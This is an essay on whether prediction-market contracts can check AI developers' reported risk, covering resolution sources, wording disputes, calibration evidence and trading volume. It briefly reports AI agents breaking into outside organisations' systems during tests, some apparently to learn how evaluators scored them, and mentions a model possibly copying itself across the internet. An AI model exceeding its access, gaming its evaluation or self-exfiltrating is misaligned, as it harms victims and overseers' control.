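The public record is mainly news reports, court papers and what developers choose to disclose. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, and the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, both draw heavily on the news, so an incident that no journalist hears of is unlikely to appear in either. Court papers are detailed but slow to appear. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A complaint contains only allegations, and a judgment may take years, so a contract has to specify whether it requires a complaint or a judgment.

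Companies listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of deciding that it is material. These filings are public, and the victim writes them rather than the AI developer. But only listed companies have to file, and they do not have to disclose whether AI played a part.

Even an honest developer may learn of an incident late. Anthropic did not discover Claude's January 2026 intrusion until August, so a contract on whether an intrusion would happen in the first quarter would have paid the wrong side if it settled in April. One remedy is to set one deadline for the event and a later one for its disclosure, although this ties up traders' money for longer.

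Outside evaluators may become a better source for settling contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to place them inside AI companies with "employee-like access" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has begun working with some. If these evaluators could publish a bare statement of whether a defined event had happened, a contract could settle on the word of someone who had seen the evidence and did not work for the developer. So far, though, their task is to assess safety practices. An exchange would also have to bar them from trading.

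### Capability thresholds

A contract on a capability threshold can settle on the developer's declaration. It might pay $1 if OpenAI states by the end of June 2027 that one of its models has reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Anyone could check whether OpenAI had made the statement, but OpenAI would decide whether to make it. A developer that understates its risk may also be slow to declare crossing a threshold.

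Developers' declarations can also be ambiguous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards but said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that requires them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. A contract on whether a developer *treats* a model as having crossed a threshold would have paid in both cases, but a contract on whether the developer *finds* that it has crossed would not have. Developers also revise their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks, so a contract on a "High" rating for persuasion would have lost its resolution source.

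Outside measurements avoid some of these problems. METR publishes a time horizon for leading models. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave an 89% chance that the horizon would exceed 20 hours during the year. By November it had reached as much as 27 hours, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

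But METR obtained that figure on a new and harder set of tasks. Someone who had bet against 20 hours could argue that the contract meant the old set, and someone who had bet on it could reply that the contract didn't specify a set. The estimates are also imprecise. In November 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A contract with a five-hour threshold would have settled against the buyers by 11 minutes, although the data were compatible with a horizon four times as long. To prevent disputes, the contract would have to specify the task set, the success rate, that the central estimate decides the outcome, and what happens if METR revises its figure or stops publishing one.

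The larger drawback is that a time horizon measures the length of software tasks, which is only indirectly related to harm. A developer's threshold for biological weapons is much more closely related to catastrophe, but outsiders can't easily test whether a model has reached it. A measurement could be both relevant and independent if governments ran it. Amodei has also called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or by organisations they license, as quoted by Ortutay. A contract could then settle on the tester's published result.

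### Regulatory triggers

Contracts on government orders, statutes and lawsuits are the easiest to resolve. Courts record lawsuits on their dockets, governments publish their orders, and legislatures publish their statutes. The developer can't delay or withhold these records.

Governments act against AI companies for many reasons besides safety. Early in 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over contract terms. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* noted that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had said the government would keep using Anthropic for six months and had signed a substantially similar contract with OpenAI. Traders' forecast of Anthropic's value at its stock market listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion but recovered within a day or two. A contract that paid whenever the government restricted a leading developer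 would have paid on this designation, even though it gave traders little reason to think Claude was dangerous.

A contract also needs rules for which legal steps count. Accrue's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon* reproduces the rules of a Polymarket contract that arose from the same dispute. An announced agreement counts even if it never takes effect. Continued use of Claude during a phase-out period does not count. A court ruling that the designation was unlawful counts only if Anthropic also gets its contract back or signs a new one. A contract on an AI safety order would need a similar rule for whether an order counts if a judge suspends it the next day.

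Another Polymarket contract was on whether the US government would remove public access to "another" Anthropic model in 2026. Orrery's *The market moved*, a page on a site that tracks such contracts, showed it at 31 cents in July and listed its resolution source only as the US government. If officials telephoned Anthropic and the company withdrew the model "voluntarily", traders could dispute whether the government had removed it. Requiring a published order would settle that dispute, but the contract would then miss any pressure that left no written record.

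### What the platforms listed in 2026

Four platforms host most of the public forecasting on AI. People trade for real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, and for play money on Manifold. On Metaculus, they submit probabilities and earn scores. Listings change constantly, so any count covers only what was listed when it was made.

In a sample of 14 Polymarket questions on AI from 2026, taken from news sites, market trackers and Polymarket's own pages, six were about money. They include *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* and one on whether the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported in October. Three asked which company would hold a given place in a ranking of AI models or agents. Two were about the launch of a model or its supply to the US government, and two were the contracts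 on the Pentagon agreement and on removing public access. Only one, on a pause in training, was about a developer's safety decision. None would have paid on an incident. The sample leans heavily towards Anthropic, so these proportions are rough.

The other platforms look similar. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026) counted 23 open Kalshi contracts about which companies would announce a stock market listing. In Manifold's April list, two of the 13 outcomes that traders rated most likely were capability thresholds, one on METR's time horizon and one on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The rest included product launches, chief executives keeping their jobs and a podcast appearance. Another would be settled by the list creator's own opinion of whether AI had become much better at using computers.

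Contracts on valuations and rankings may dominate partly because their outcomes are easy to determine. Accrue's *Anthropic vs OpenAI higher valuation on December 31* reproduces rules that specify which data pages to consult and require a switch to official exchange data once a company is listed. No comparable data exist for AI incidents.

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list drawn up in 2023 for the funder Open Philanthropy, separates questions suitable for a forecasting tournament from questions that may be impossible to resolve. Several of the questions it ranks as most important are in the second group. One is how likely the first model trained with ten or more times GPT-4's computing power is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. A contract could settle on whether a model had done this, but not on how likely it had been to do so.

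### The contract on a pause at Anthropic

The pause contract shows how much can depend on one verb, "pauses". On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Traders had some reason to expect a pause, because *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued in September that AI developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. 24/7 Wall St. took the price as the chance that Anthropic would halt training altogether, and warned investors in chips and data centres.

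On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January". Given those dates, the contract should have paid nothing, because it had expired by the time the delay began. If the deadline had been 31 December, the outcome would have been much harder to decide.

Journalists described the event differently. Ortutay, for the Associated Press, and Lotz (2026), for Axios in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, both wrote that Anthropic was delaying training. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) stated that the company had "paused the general release" of new advanced models, which is a different event. The LessWrong post that quotes the passage, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*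 (StanislavKrym, 2026), uses "paused" for the training itself. In the same essay, Amodei calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both infeasible and undesirable. Many Polymarket contracts, including the one on the Pentagon, allow settlement on "a consensus of credible reporting". Here the reporters agreed that Anthropic had slowed something down, but they disagreed about what it had slowed and whether to call it a pause.

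Other platforms' wordings would have produced opposite results from the same facts. A Metaculus question, copied in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, required a developer to announce a pause of any length on all training runs above a certain size, citing safety. Its deadline was the end of 2025, but an identical question for 2026 would probably have resolved as "no", because Anthropic delayed only one model.

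By contrast, Manifold's market *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* covers any "meaningful limitation" announced before 2027 with safety as the main reason, and gives halting the training of specific models as an example. It applies to companies worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic was worth about 15 times that. The November delay probably meets these terms.

Neither wording accounts for a pause that is not real. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Outsiders could not easily tell, so traders would have to rely on Anthropic's announcement or wait for an evaluator with access to its computing records.

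A pause is an odd precursor to use against a developer's risk rating. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay, and its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If the delay succeeds, it makes a catastrophe less likely. So a price of 40%, even if correct, would not have shown that Anthropic's rating was too low.

### Testing a contract on real incidents

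An incident would be a better precursor, if someone could write a contract on it that settled predictably. Here is a plausible first draft:

> This contract pays $1 if, during 2026, an autonomous AI system causes damage to an organisation other than its developer by breaking into that organisation's computers.

The events of 2026 provide two tests. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluators were scoring them. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its Claude models. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

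Most readers would expect the contract to pay. Yet someone who had sold it could dispute three of its words.

| Word | Reading that favours the seller | Reading that favours the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| "autonomous" | People started the systems and gave them hacking tasks, so neither test counts. | Nobody chose the real victims, so both count. |
| "causes" | Human failures made the break-ins possible, so the AI was not the sole cause. | The break-ins would not have happened without the AI's actions. |
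| "damage" | Only lasting loss of data, money or service counts, and the victims may never publish it. | The cost of investigating and securing the systems is enough. |

All three conditions must hold, so the seller needs to win only one of these arguments. California's lawsuit wouldn't resolve them either. It alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards, which could be true even if the agents were also a cause.

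A second draft replaces the disputed words with facts that someone could confirm:

> This contract pays $1 if an AI developer, a government agency or a court publicly confirms by 30 June 2027 that, during 2026, an AI system entered the computers of an organisation other than its developer, without that organisation's permission and without any person intending it to. It pays even if the entry involved human error, happened in a test or did no harm.

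The break-in at Hugging Face satisfies this version because OpenAI has acknowledged it. The incidents Anthropic disclosed also qualify, because a tester who sends a model against a simulated target does not intend it to enter a real one. The January intrusion counts because this version allows a later date for disclosure.

The contract is now much less useful as a check on reported risk. Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, so a 2027 version might trade at 95 cents. But hardly any such intrusions lead to catastrophe. If one in 100,000 did, the price would imply a minimum risk of about 0.001%, far below the 0.1% that the developer in the earlier example reported.

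The contract therefore needs a measure of severity that doesn't reopen the argument over "damage". It could count victims, for example by requiring unauthorised entry to at least 20 organisations, or it could require that the developer took more than 30 days to notice the intrusion. The January intrusion would easily pass the 30-day test. A long delay is also closer to the loss of control that people fear, but the contract would still depend on the developer's account of when it found out.

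Damage in dollars is hard to measure, so a contract with a $1 billion threshold has to name whose estimate counts. Otherwise, traders will each use their own. The usual figure for the damage from NotPetya, for example, a destructive computer worm that spread worldwide in 2017, is $10 billion, which comes from a White House estimate.

"AI-enabled" may be the weakest term in the cyberattack contract. Many attackers presumably now use AI for something, if only to translate an email, and investigators may never learn what the AI contributed. Abaluck's requirement that AI's contribution be necessary or substantial would exclude trivial uses, but someone must still judge what is substantial.

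### Who settles a disagreement

Who decides the outcome of a contract depends on the platform. Kalshi decides outcomes itself under its exchange rules. On Manifold the person who wrote the question usually decides, and on Metaculus the staff do. Polymarket relies on a system called UMA for many of its contracts. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and others have a short time to challenge the proposal by posting their own bond. If the challenges persist, holders of UMA's digital token vote. The system allows them to vote on contracts they have bet on.

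A contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025 drew more than $200 million in trades. In late June he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Traders proposed "yes", others challenged it, and the token holders voted "no" because, they held, no consensus of credible reporting had confirmed a suit. The dispute was only about what to call the clothes, which millions of people had seen in photographs. A vote on whether a set of AI agents had been "autonomous" would involve the same difficulty over definitions, with far less public evidence.

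In March 2025 another vote settled a contract as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, but the two countries had not signed one. By some accounts, a single holder cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification, but refused to give refunds.

Clear wording can prevent such disputes even when the facts change at the last minute. Manifold's *Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.6 unavailable via Anthropic API* was a contract on whether programmers would have lost access to two old models by 23 October 2025, the day after Anthropic planned to retire them. Its wording specified that continued access "for any reason" meant "no", and anyone with an account could test whether the models still worked. A day or two before the deadline, Anthropic determined the outcome by editing its documentation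 to postpone the retirement by a week, and the contract settled as "no". A successor, *Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.6 retired on newly postponed date*, settled as "yes".

Few incidents are this easy to test. *AI safety forecasting questions* proposes that a "resolution council" use its own judgement to settle questions that have no clear source for the answer. If the council's members had no money at stake and published their reasons, their rulings on words like "autonomous" could be more credible than those of anonymous token holders. But the list acknowledges that a council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters about how much risk a training run had carried.

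## How accurate are market prices on events like these?

Once a contract has settled, anyone can compare its price with what happened. Economists have done this for hundreds of thousands of contracts on elections, sport, interest rates and the weather. Contracts on AI make up only a small share of that record, and almost none of it covers AI incidents.

### Scoring a forecast

Prices are calibrated if events happen as often as the prices imply, so that contracts trading at 20 cents pay out 20% of the time. But prices can be calibrated without showing which events are more likely. Suppose two of ten contracts pay out. A forecaster who gave all ten a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't distinguish the two events that happened from the eight that didn't. A forecaster who gave 70% to the two that happened and 5% to the others is less well calibrated, because the events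 given 70% happened every time, but those forecasts are more useful.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The two forecasters score

(2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.16

(2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.05²) ÷ 10 = 0.02

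Scores are comparable only between people who forecast the same events, because almost everyone gets a low score on rare events. Someone who says a hundred events are impossible also scores 0.02 if two of them happen.

### Whose belief a price measures

Even if traders are right, a market price may not closely track what they believe. Manski (2004) showed this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assuming that traders care only about expected profit, stake their whole budget, and have budgets unrelated to their beliefs. When a contract on a cyberattack costs 12 cents, a dollar buys 8.3 contracts that pay if the attack happens, or 1.1 that pay if it doesn't. Each contract on one outcome must be matched by a contract on the other, so 12% of the money must be on the attack and 88% against it.

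On these assumptions, a price of 12 cents means that 12% of traders put the probability above 12%, but we can't tell from the price how far above. If those traders are certain the attack will happen and everyone else puts the probability just under 12%, the average belief is about 23%. If they put it barely above 12% and everyone else thinks the attack is impossible, the average is about 1.4%. For a price *p*, the average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

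Few real traders bet everything they have on a small edge. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, gave traders a standard form of caution, logarithmic utility, under which a trader who believes the probability is *q* buys

wealth × (*q* − *p*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

contracts, and sells if the result is negative. Purchases and sales balance only when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. With other plausible attitudes to risk, and beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within about one point of the average.

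A one-point gap matters little at a price of 50 cents, but it is half of a 2-cent price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also found that the gaps are largest for prices near 0 and 100 cents. A contract on a serious AI incident would often trade at a few cents, so its price would be a rougher guide to opinion than an election price, even if every trader were well informed.

### Unlikely events and distant deadlines

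Horse-racing bettors have long overpaid for longshots and underpaid for favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Most contracts on AI incidents would be longshots, so the same bias could push their prices too high. If it did, the minimum risk calculated from those prices would also be too high, and a developer could look careless when it isn't.

The bias is worst when the deadline is far away. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, studied 1,787 long-running markets on the now-closed exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. For political events, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices were further off when more than 100 days remained, which fits their model, in which traders earn nothing on money tied up in a distant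 contract.

Newer and much larger data sets show the same pattern. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, and fitted

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds implied by the price

where log-odds are the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If *a* is near zero and *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the average *b* rose from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 more than a month ahead. In politics it was 1.73 at that distance.

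These slopes could change the verdict on a developer. In the running example, a price of 12 cents put the minimum risk at 0.6%, six times the reported 0.1%. If the market is more than a month from settlement, and *a* is ignored, a slope of 1.32 turns 12 cents into a probability of about 7%, and the political slope turns it into about 3%. The minimum risk falls to 0.34% with the first slope, about three times the developer's number, and to 0.15% with the second, less than twice that number. None of Le's categories is AI, so nobody can say which slope to use, and a developer would have a strong incentive to argue for the steepest.

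Larger stakes didn't make political prices more accurate. On Kalshi, *b* was 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract, though the difference was not robust on Polymarket. Sponsors may therefore not get more accurate prices by spending large sums.

Le leaves out prices below 5 cents, so the best recent evidence on the cheapest contracts comes from *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), which analysed 588 million Polymarket trades up to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, although the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar.

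The result depends on how contracts are weighted. Longshots lost 6.3% when every contract has equal weight, but gained 4.1% when contracts on the same event are pooled first and every event has equal weight. The loss is concentrated in events with many contracts, such as an election with one contract per candidate, and in events that attracted the most longshot money. A single contract on an AI incident may therefore be less biased than the headline figure suggests. But in Polymarket's technology category, the closest to AI, longshots lost 21% with contracts weighted equally and 19% with all the money pooled, although the 19% estimate is compatible with no loss.

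Correcting for the 19% loss would lower the minimum risk by only a fifth, which is small compared with a sixfold gap. The pooled figures imply that the average longshot cost about 1.2 cents and paid out slightly less than 1% of the time. However, the same study pools purchases made months before a market closed with purchases made minutes before, so it may understate the error in the price of a contract with a year to run.

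A low price sometimes has almost nothing to do with probability. In February 2021, a Polymarket contract implied a 6% chance that Donald Trump would be president again by the end of March. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) describes an attempt to bet against it that stalled because the money still had not reached the account after two days.

The bias isn't universal. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) finds that the main error was the reverse. Outcomes priced between 75 and 95 cents in the last hours before the daily temperature peak were overpriced, by around ten percentage points six hours before the peak. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that Kalshi's prices for parlays, which pay only if several sporting results all occur, were higher than the product of the separate results' prices. A contract that requires an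 attack, the involvement of AI and a billion dollars of damage also combines several conditions. These conditions aren't independent, so multiplying their separate prices wouldn't give the correct price for the contract, but traders may similarly overprice it.

### Where Kalshi has done best

The most favourable evidence comes from forecasts of economic statistics. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compares Kalshi's prices since 2022 with established forecasts. On the day of release, Kalshi's median forecast of headline inflation missed by an average of 0.063 percentage points, against 0.081 for Bloomberg's consensus of economists. The two were about equally accurate for core inflation and unemployment, and Kalshi was not significantly worse in any comparison.

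Kalshi's median forecast of the Federal Reserve's interest rate was correct on the day before every meeting in the sample. Futures prices were wrong for one meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders put more weight on the larger of two possible cuts. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's errors were similar to those of the professional forecasters the New York Fed surveys.

The paper also gives two reasons for caution about prices on rare events. Contracts on extreme outcomes traded so little that their prices were often stale. Diercks and colleagues also found some evidence that prices overstated the odds of high inflation and high unemployment, which they attributed to risk premia. People will pay more than the fair price for a contract that pays out in bad times, just as they do for insurance. A company that feared an AI-enabled cyberattack might buy a contract on one as insurance and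 push its price above the probability of an attack.

Inflation is also unusually well suited to prediction markets. The government publishes a figure every month using a known method, there are decades of past data, and professional economists forecast it. AI incidents, by contrast, have few precedents, and the public may not learn of them until months later, as with the break-ins of 2026.

### Asking a panel instead

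A sponsor who distrusts thin markets could instead pay a panel of forecasters to state probabilities and score their accuracy afterwards. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports the first large experiment to compare markets with forecasting polls. More than 2,400 people were randomly assigned either to a market, which ranked them by earnings, or to polls, which ranked them by Brier score. Over two seasons, they forecast 261 geopolitical events.

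Market prices beat the simple average of the polls in both seasons. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the result for past miscalibration. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the teams had up to 15 members. Some of the polls' advantage may come from the statistical adjustments, which a sponsor could partly apply to market prices too.

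The panels' lead was greatest at the start of long questions, where Page and Clemen also found markets weakest. A check on a developer would often need an answer then, with most of a year still to go. It could use both panels and prices. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining prices with people's stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so traders apparently knew things that their trades did not reveal.

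### The record on AI

Forecasts of AI have mostly underestimated how fast it would progress. In an early example from the board game Go, Metaculus put the chance that a program would beat a professional at 30% before the result of AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui, and at about 90% afterwards, according to Astral Codex Ten. A single forecast of 30% for something that happens isn't a serious error, so the evidence for underestimation comes from the accumulation of such cases.

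In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, began a series of contests to forecast AI performance on benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The median forecast for the best MATH score in mid-2022 was about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Metaculus and Steinhardt were the best calibrated over the contests of 2021 to 2023. Hypermind's superforecasters, who had strong records on other subjects, underestimated progress the most. They were still underestimating it in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

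*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which AI experts did worse than the forecasters. The two accounts agree on the direction of the errors but not on which group to trust, so it is hard to choose a panel by credentials.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a larger sample. In 2022 it recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks, and by mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Their accuracy differed on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored well above expectations on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages), and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. According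 to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, while experts assigned 24.6%.

These three misses are closer to one large mistake than to three independent ones, because the same few models raised the scores on all three benchmarks. A forecaster who underestimated those models would have been wrong about every benchmark.

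A sudden advance also doesn't prove that forecasts were bad. *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts one on the FrontierMath benchmark as a surprise: the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release in late 2024. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026, 14 months after that tier launched with a best score of about 5%. Both advances were fast, but they count against a forecaster only if that forecaster had published a lower forecast beforehand.

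Few market prices on AI can be checked yet, and their accuracy is mixed. Manifold's traders gave METR's time horizon an 89% chance of passing 20 hours, which it did, and Polymarket's traders gave Anthropic a 40% chance of pausing training in October, which it did not. If both contracts settled accordingly, their Brier scores would be about 0.01 and 0.16. Two outcomes are too few to judge whether either price was reasonable.

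None of this measures how well anyone forecasts harm. If models improve faster than traders expect, prices on capability thresholds will probably be too low, and prices on incidents may be too low for the same reason. But harm also depends on attackers, defenders and luck, and the favourite-longshot bias pushes the price of an unlikely incident up. Which error is larger is unknown, and only settled contracts on incidents could show it.

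### How many contracts it would take

Suppose a sponsor wants to know whether AI incidents priced at 2 cents really happen 2% of the time, or 5%. With 20 settled contracts, the chance of seeing no incident at all is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% if the true rate is 2%

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% if the true rate is 5%

so a clean record would be unsurprising in either case. With 200 contracts, the expected number of incidents is four at the lower rate and ten at the higher one. The sponsor could decide to reject the 2% figure if eight or more occurred. By the binomial formula, eight or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time if the true rate were 2%, and about 79% of the time if it were 5%. So roughly 200 contracts give a reasonable test, with a one-in-five chance of missing the error. At ten contracts a year, that would take two decades.

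Using the Brier score doesn't shorten the time needed to judge whether forecasts are accurate. If the true rate is 2%, a forecaster who always says 2% has an expected score of 0.0196, and one who always says 5% has an expected score of 0.0205. A single incident changes the gap between their total scores by as much as about 28 contracts without one, so their ranking would depend on luck for years.

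The calculation assumes that the contracts are independent, but one new model could cause several incidents at once, and correlated outcomes increase the number of contracts required. If the contracts come in groups of four and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction multiplies the number required by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5, or 2.5, which raises it to 500. Polymarket's traded technology contracts did come in groups, averaging about four per event in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data.

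A large discrepancy is much easier to detect. In the running example, the developer's implied cap is 2% and the market price is 12 cents. If 35 similar, independent contracts showed the same disagreement, three or more events would be good evidence against the developers' figures, because that would happen about 3% of the time if the true rate were 2% and about 81% of the time if it were 12%. A market could plausibly settle that many contracts within a few years if someone lists them. Such a result would show that developers as a group had set their caps too low, but it would not show that a particular developer had.

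### Scoring without an outcome

Some methods pay forecasters without waiting for the event. For questions beyond 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. According to a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute, superforecasters did better at this than experts, and people with higher scores in both groups tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, perhaps only because they are a small community who talk a lot. They were also the group that underestimated AI progress the most. Specialists may also misjudge what their colleagues think. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey on when computers might have experiences of their own, AI research and policy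 experts guessed on average that their group's median answer would be 32%, but it was 50%.

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. People earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of a laboratory's staff say that its reported risk is too low, when staff had predicted 15%, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. Self-resolving markets instead pay earlier traders according to how well their forecasts match a later trader's, and close at random so that nobody knows who will be last. Under both methods, someone who expects the others to be honest has good reason to be honest too. But in a self-resolving market, an employee who believes an attack is 12% likely, and expects colleagues to protect the company by saying 2%, earns the most by also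 saying 2%. If everyone reasons this way, the forecasts will agree closely and traders will be paid as though their forecasts had been accurate.

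## Would enough people trade these contracts?

Traders bet $5.7 billion on the 2026 World Cup final through Kalshi and Polymarket, according to Fortune, but they have bet very little on AI safety. Traders correct a wrong price only if they find it worth trading against, so prediction markets can check developers' reported risk only if people want to trade the contracts.

### The money on AI contracts

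The table below compares volume, the total value of all trades since a contract opened. The election figures come from *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026). The AI figures come from Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), the trackers PredictMarketCap and Struct (*U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*), and Polymarket.

| Subject | Kind | Volume | Date of figure |
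|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 US elections | Election | $8.5 billion | Final |
| 2026 World Cup final | Sport | $5.7 billion | July 2026 |
| 2026 US midterms | Election | $2.7 billion | November 2026 |
| Which laboratory has the best model (dozens of contracts) | AI ranking | $25 million | March 2026 |
| Sale of the AI company Perplexity before 2027 | AI deal | $2.4 million | March 2026 |
| Release of Claude 5 by 31 March 2026 | AI launch | $997,000 | March 2026 |
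| Anthropic's valuation at its listing (eight outcomes) | AI valuation | $319,000 | November 2026 |
| A US law restricting AI before 2027 | AI safety | $96,000 | June 2026 |

The only safety contract in the table pays if Congress enacts a law that restricts how companies build, train or use AI, or that requires human oversight. By June, 597 people had made 1,678 trades averaging about $57, and unfilled offers totaled $13,492. Orrery's page on the contract recorded no trades on one day in April, but the displayed price still rose by half a cent to 27 cents, presumably because someone had changed an offer.

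Volume also makes a market look bigger than it is, since a contract that changes hands ten times counts ten times. Open interest, the value of the contracts people still hold, is a better measure of how much money is at stake. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* reports $5 million of volume on JD Vance winning the presidency in 2028, but less than $500,000 of open interest at prices between 20 and 30 cents. Some volume also comes from people trading with themselves. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026), which covers 600 Polymarket markets, found that this made up 1% of trading in the median market and 22% in the worst.

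For the check on developers, the spread between the prices at which someone can immediately buy and sell matters more than either figure. On 4 November, Polymarket showed a 7% chance that Anthropic's valuation would be between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, but a buyer had to pay 11.1 cents and a seller could get only 3.2 cents. If the contract on the billion-dollar cyberattack had those prices, and 5% of such attacks led to catastrophe, the minimum risk could be anywhere from 0.16% to 0.56%. A reported risk of 0.1% would be too low either way, but perhaps by only a little.

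That spread was unusually wide. Dubach found a median spread of about 4% of the midpoint for contracts near 50 cents and 13% to 18% for contracts under 10 cents, so a typical 5-cent contract has a spread of less than a cent. But four fifths of the markets in the sample were about cryptocurrency or sport, which attract more dealers than AI legislation does.

The platforms' growth may not bring more trading to these contracts. Kalshi's volume reached about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of it on parlays, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). An Asterisk article identified 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts that might inform a real decision. Trading in them peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and fell to about $466 million by early 2026. The median contract's volume fell from $81,000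 to $42,000.

### Why so few people trade

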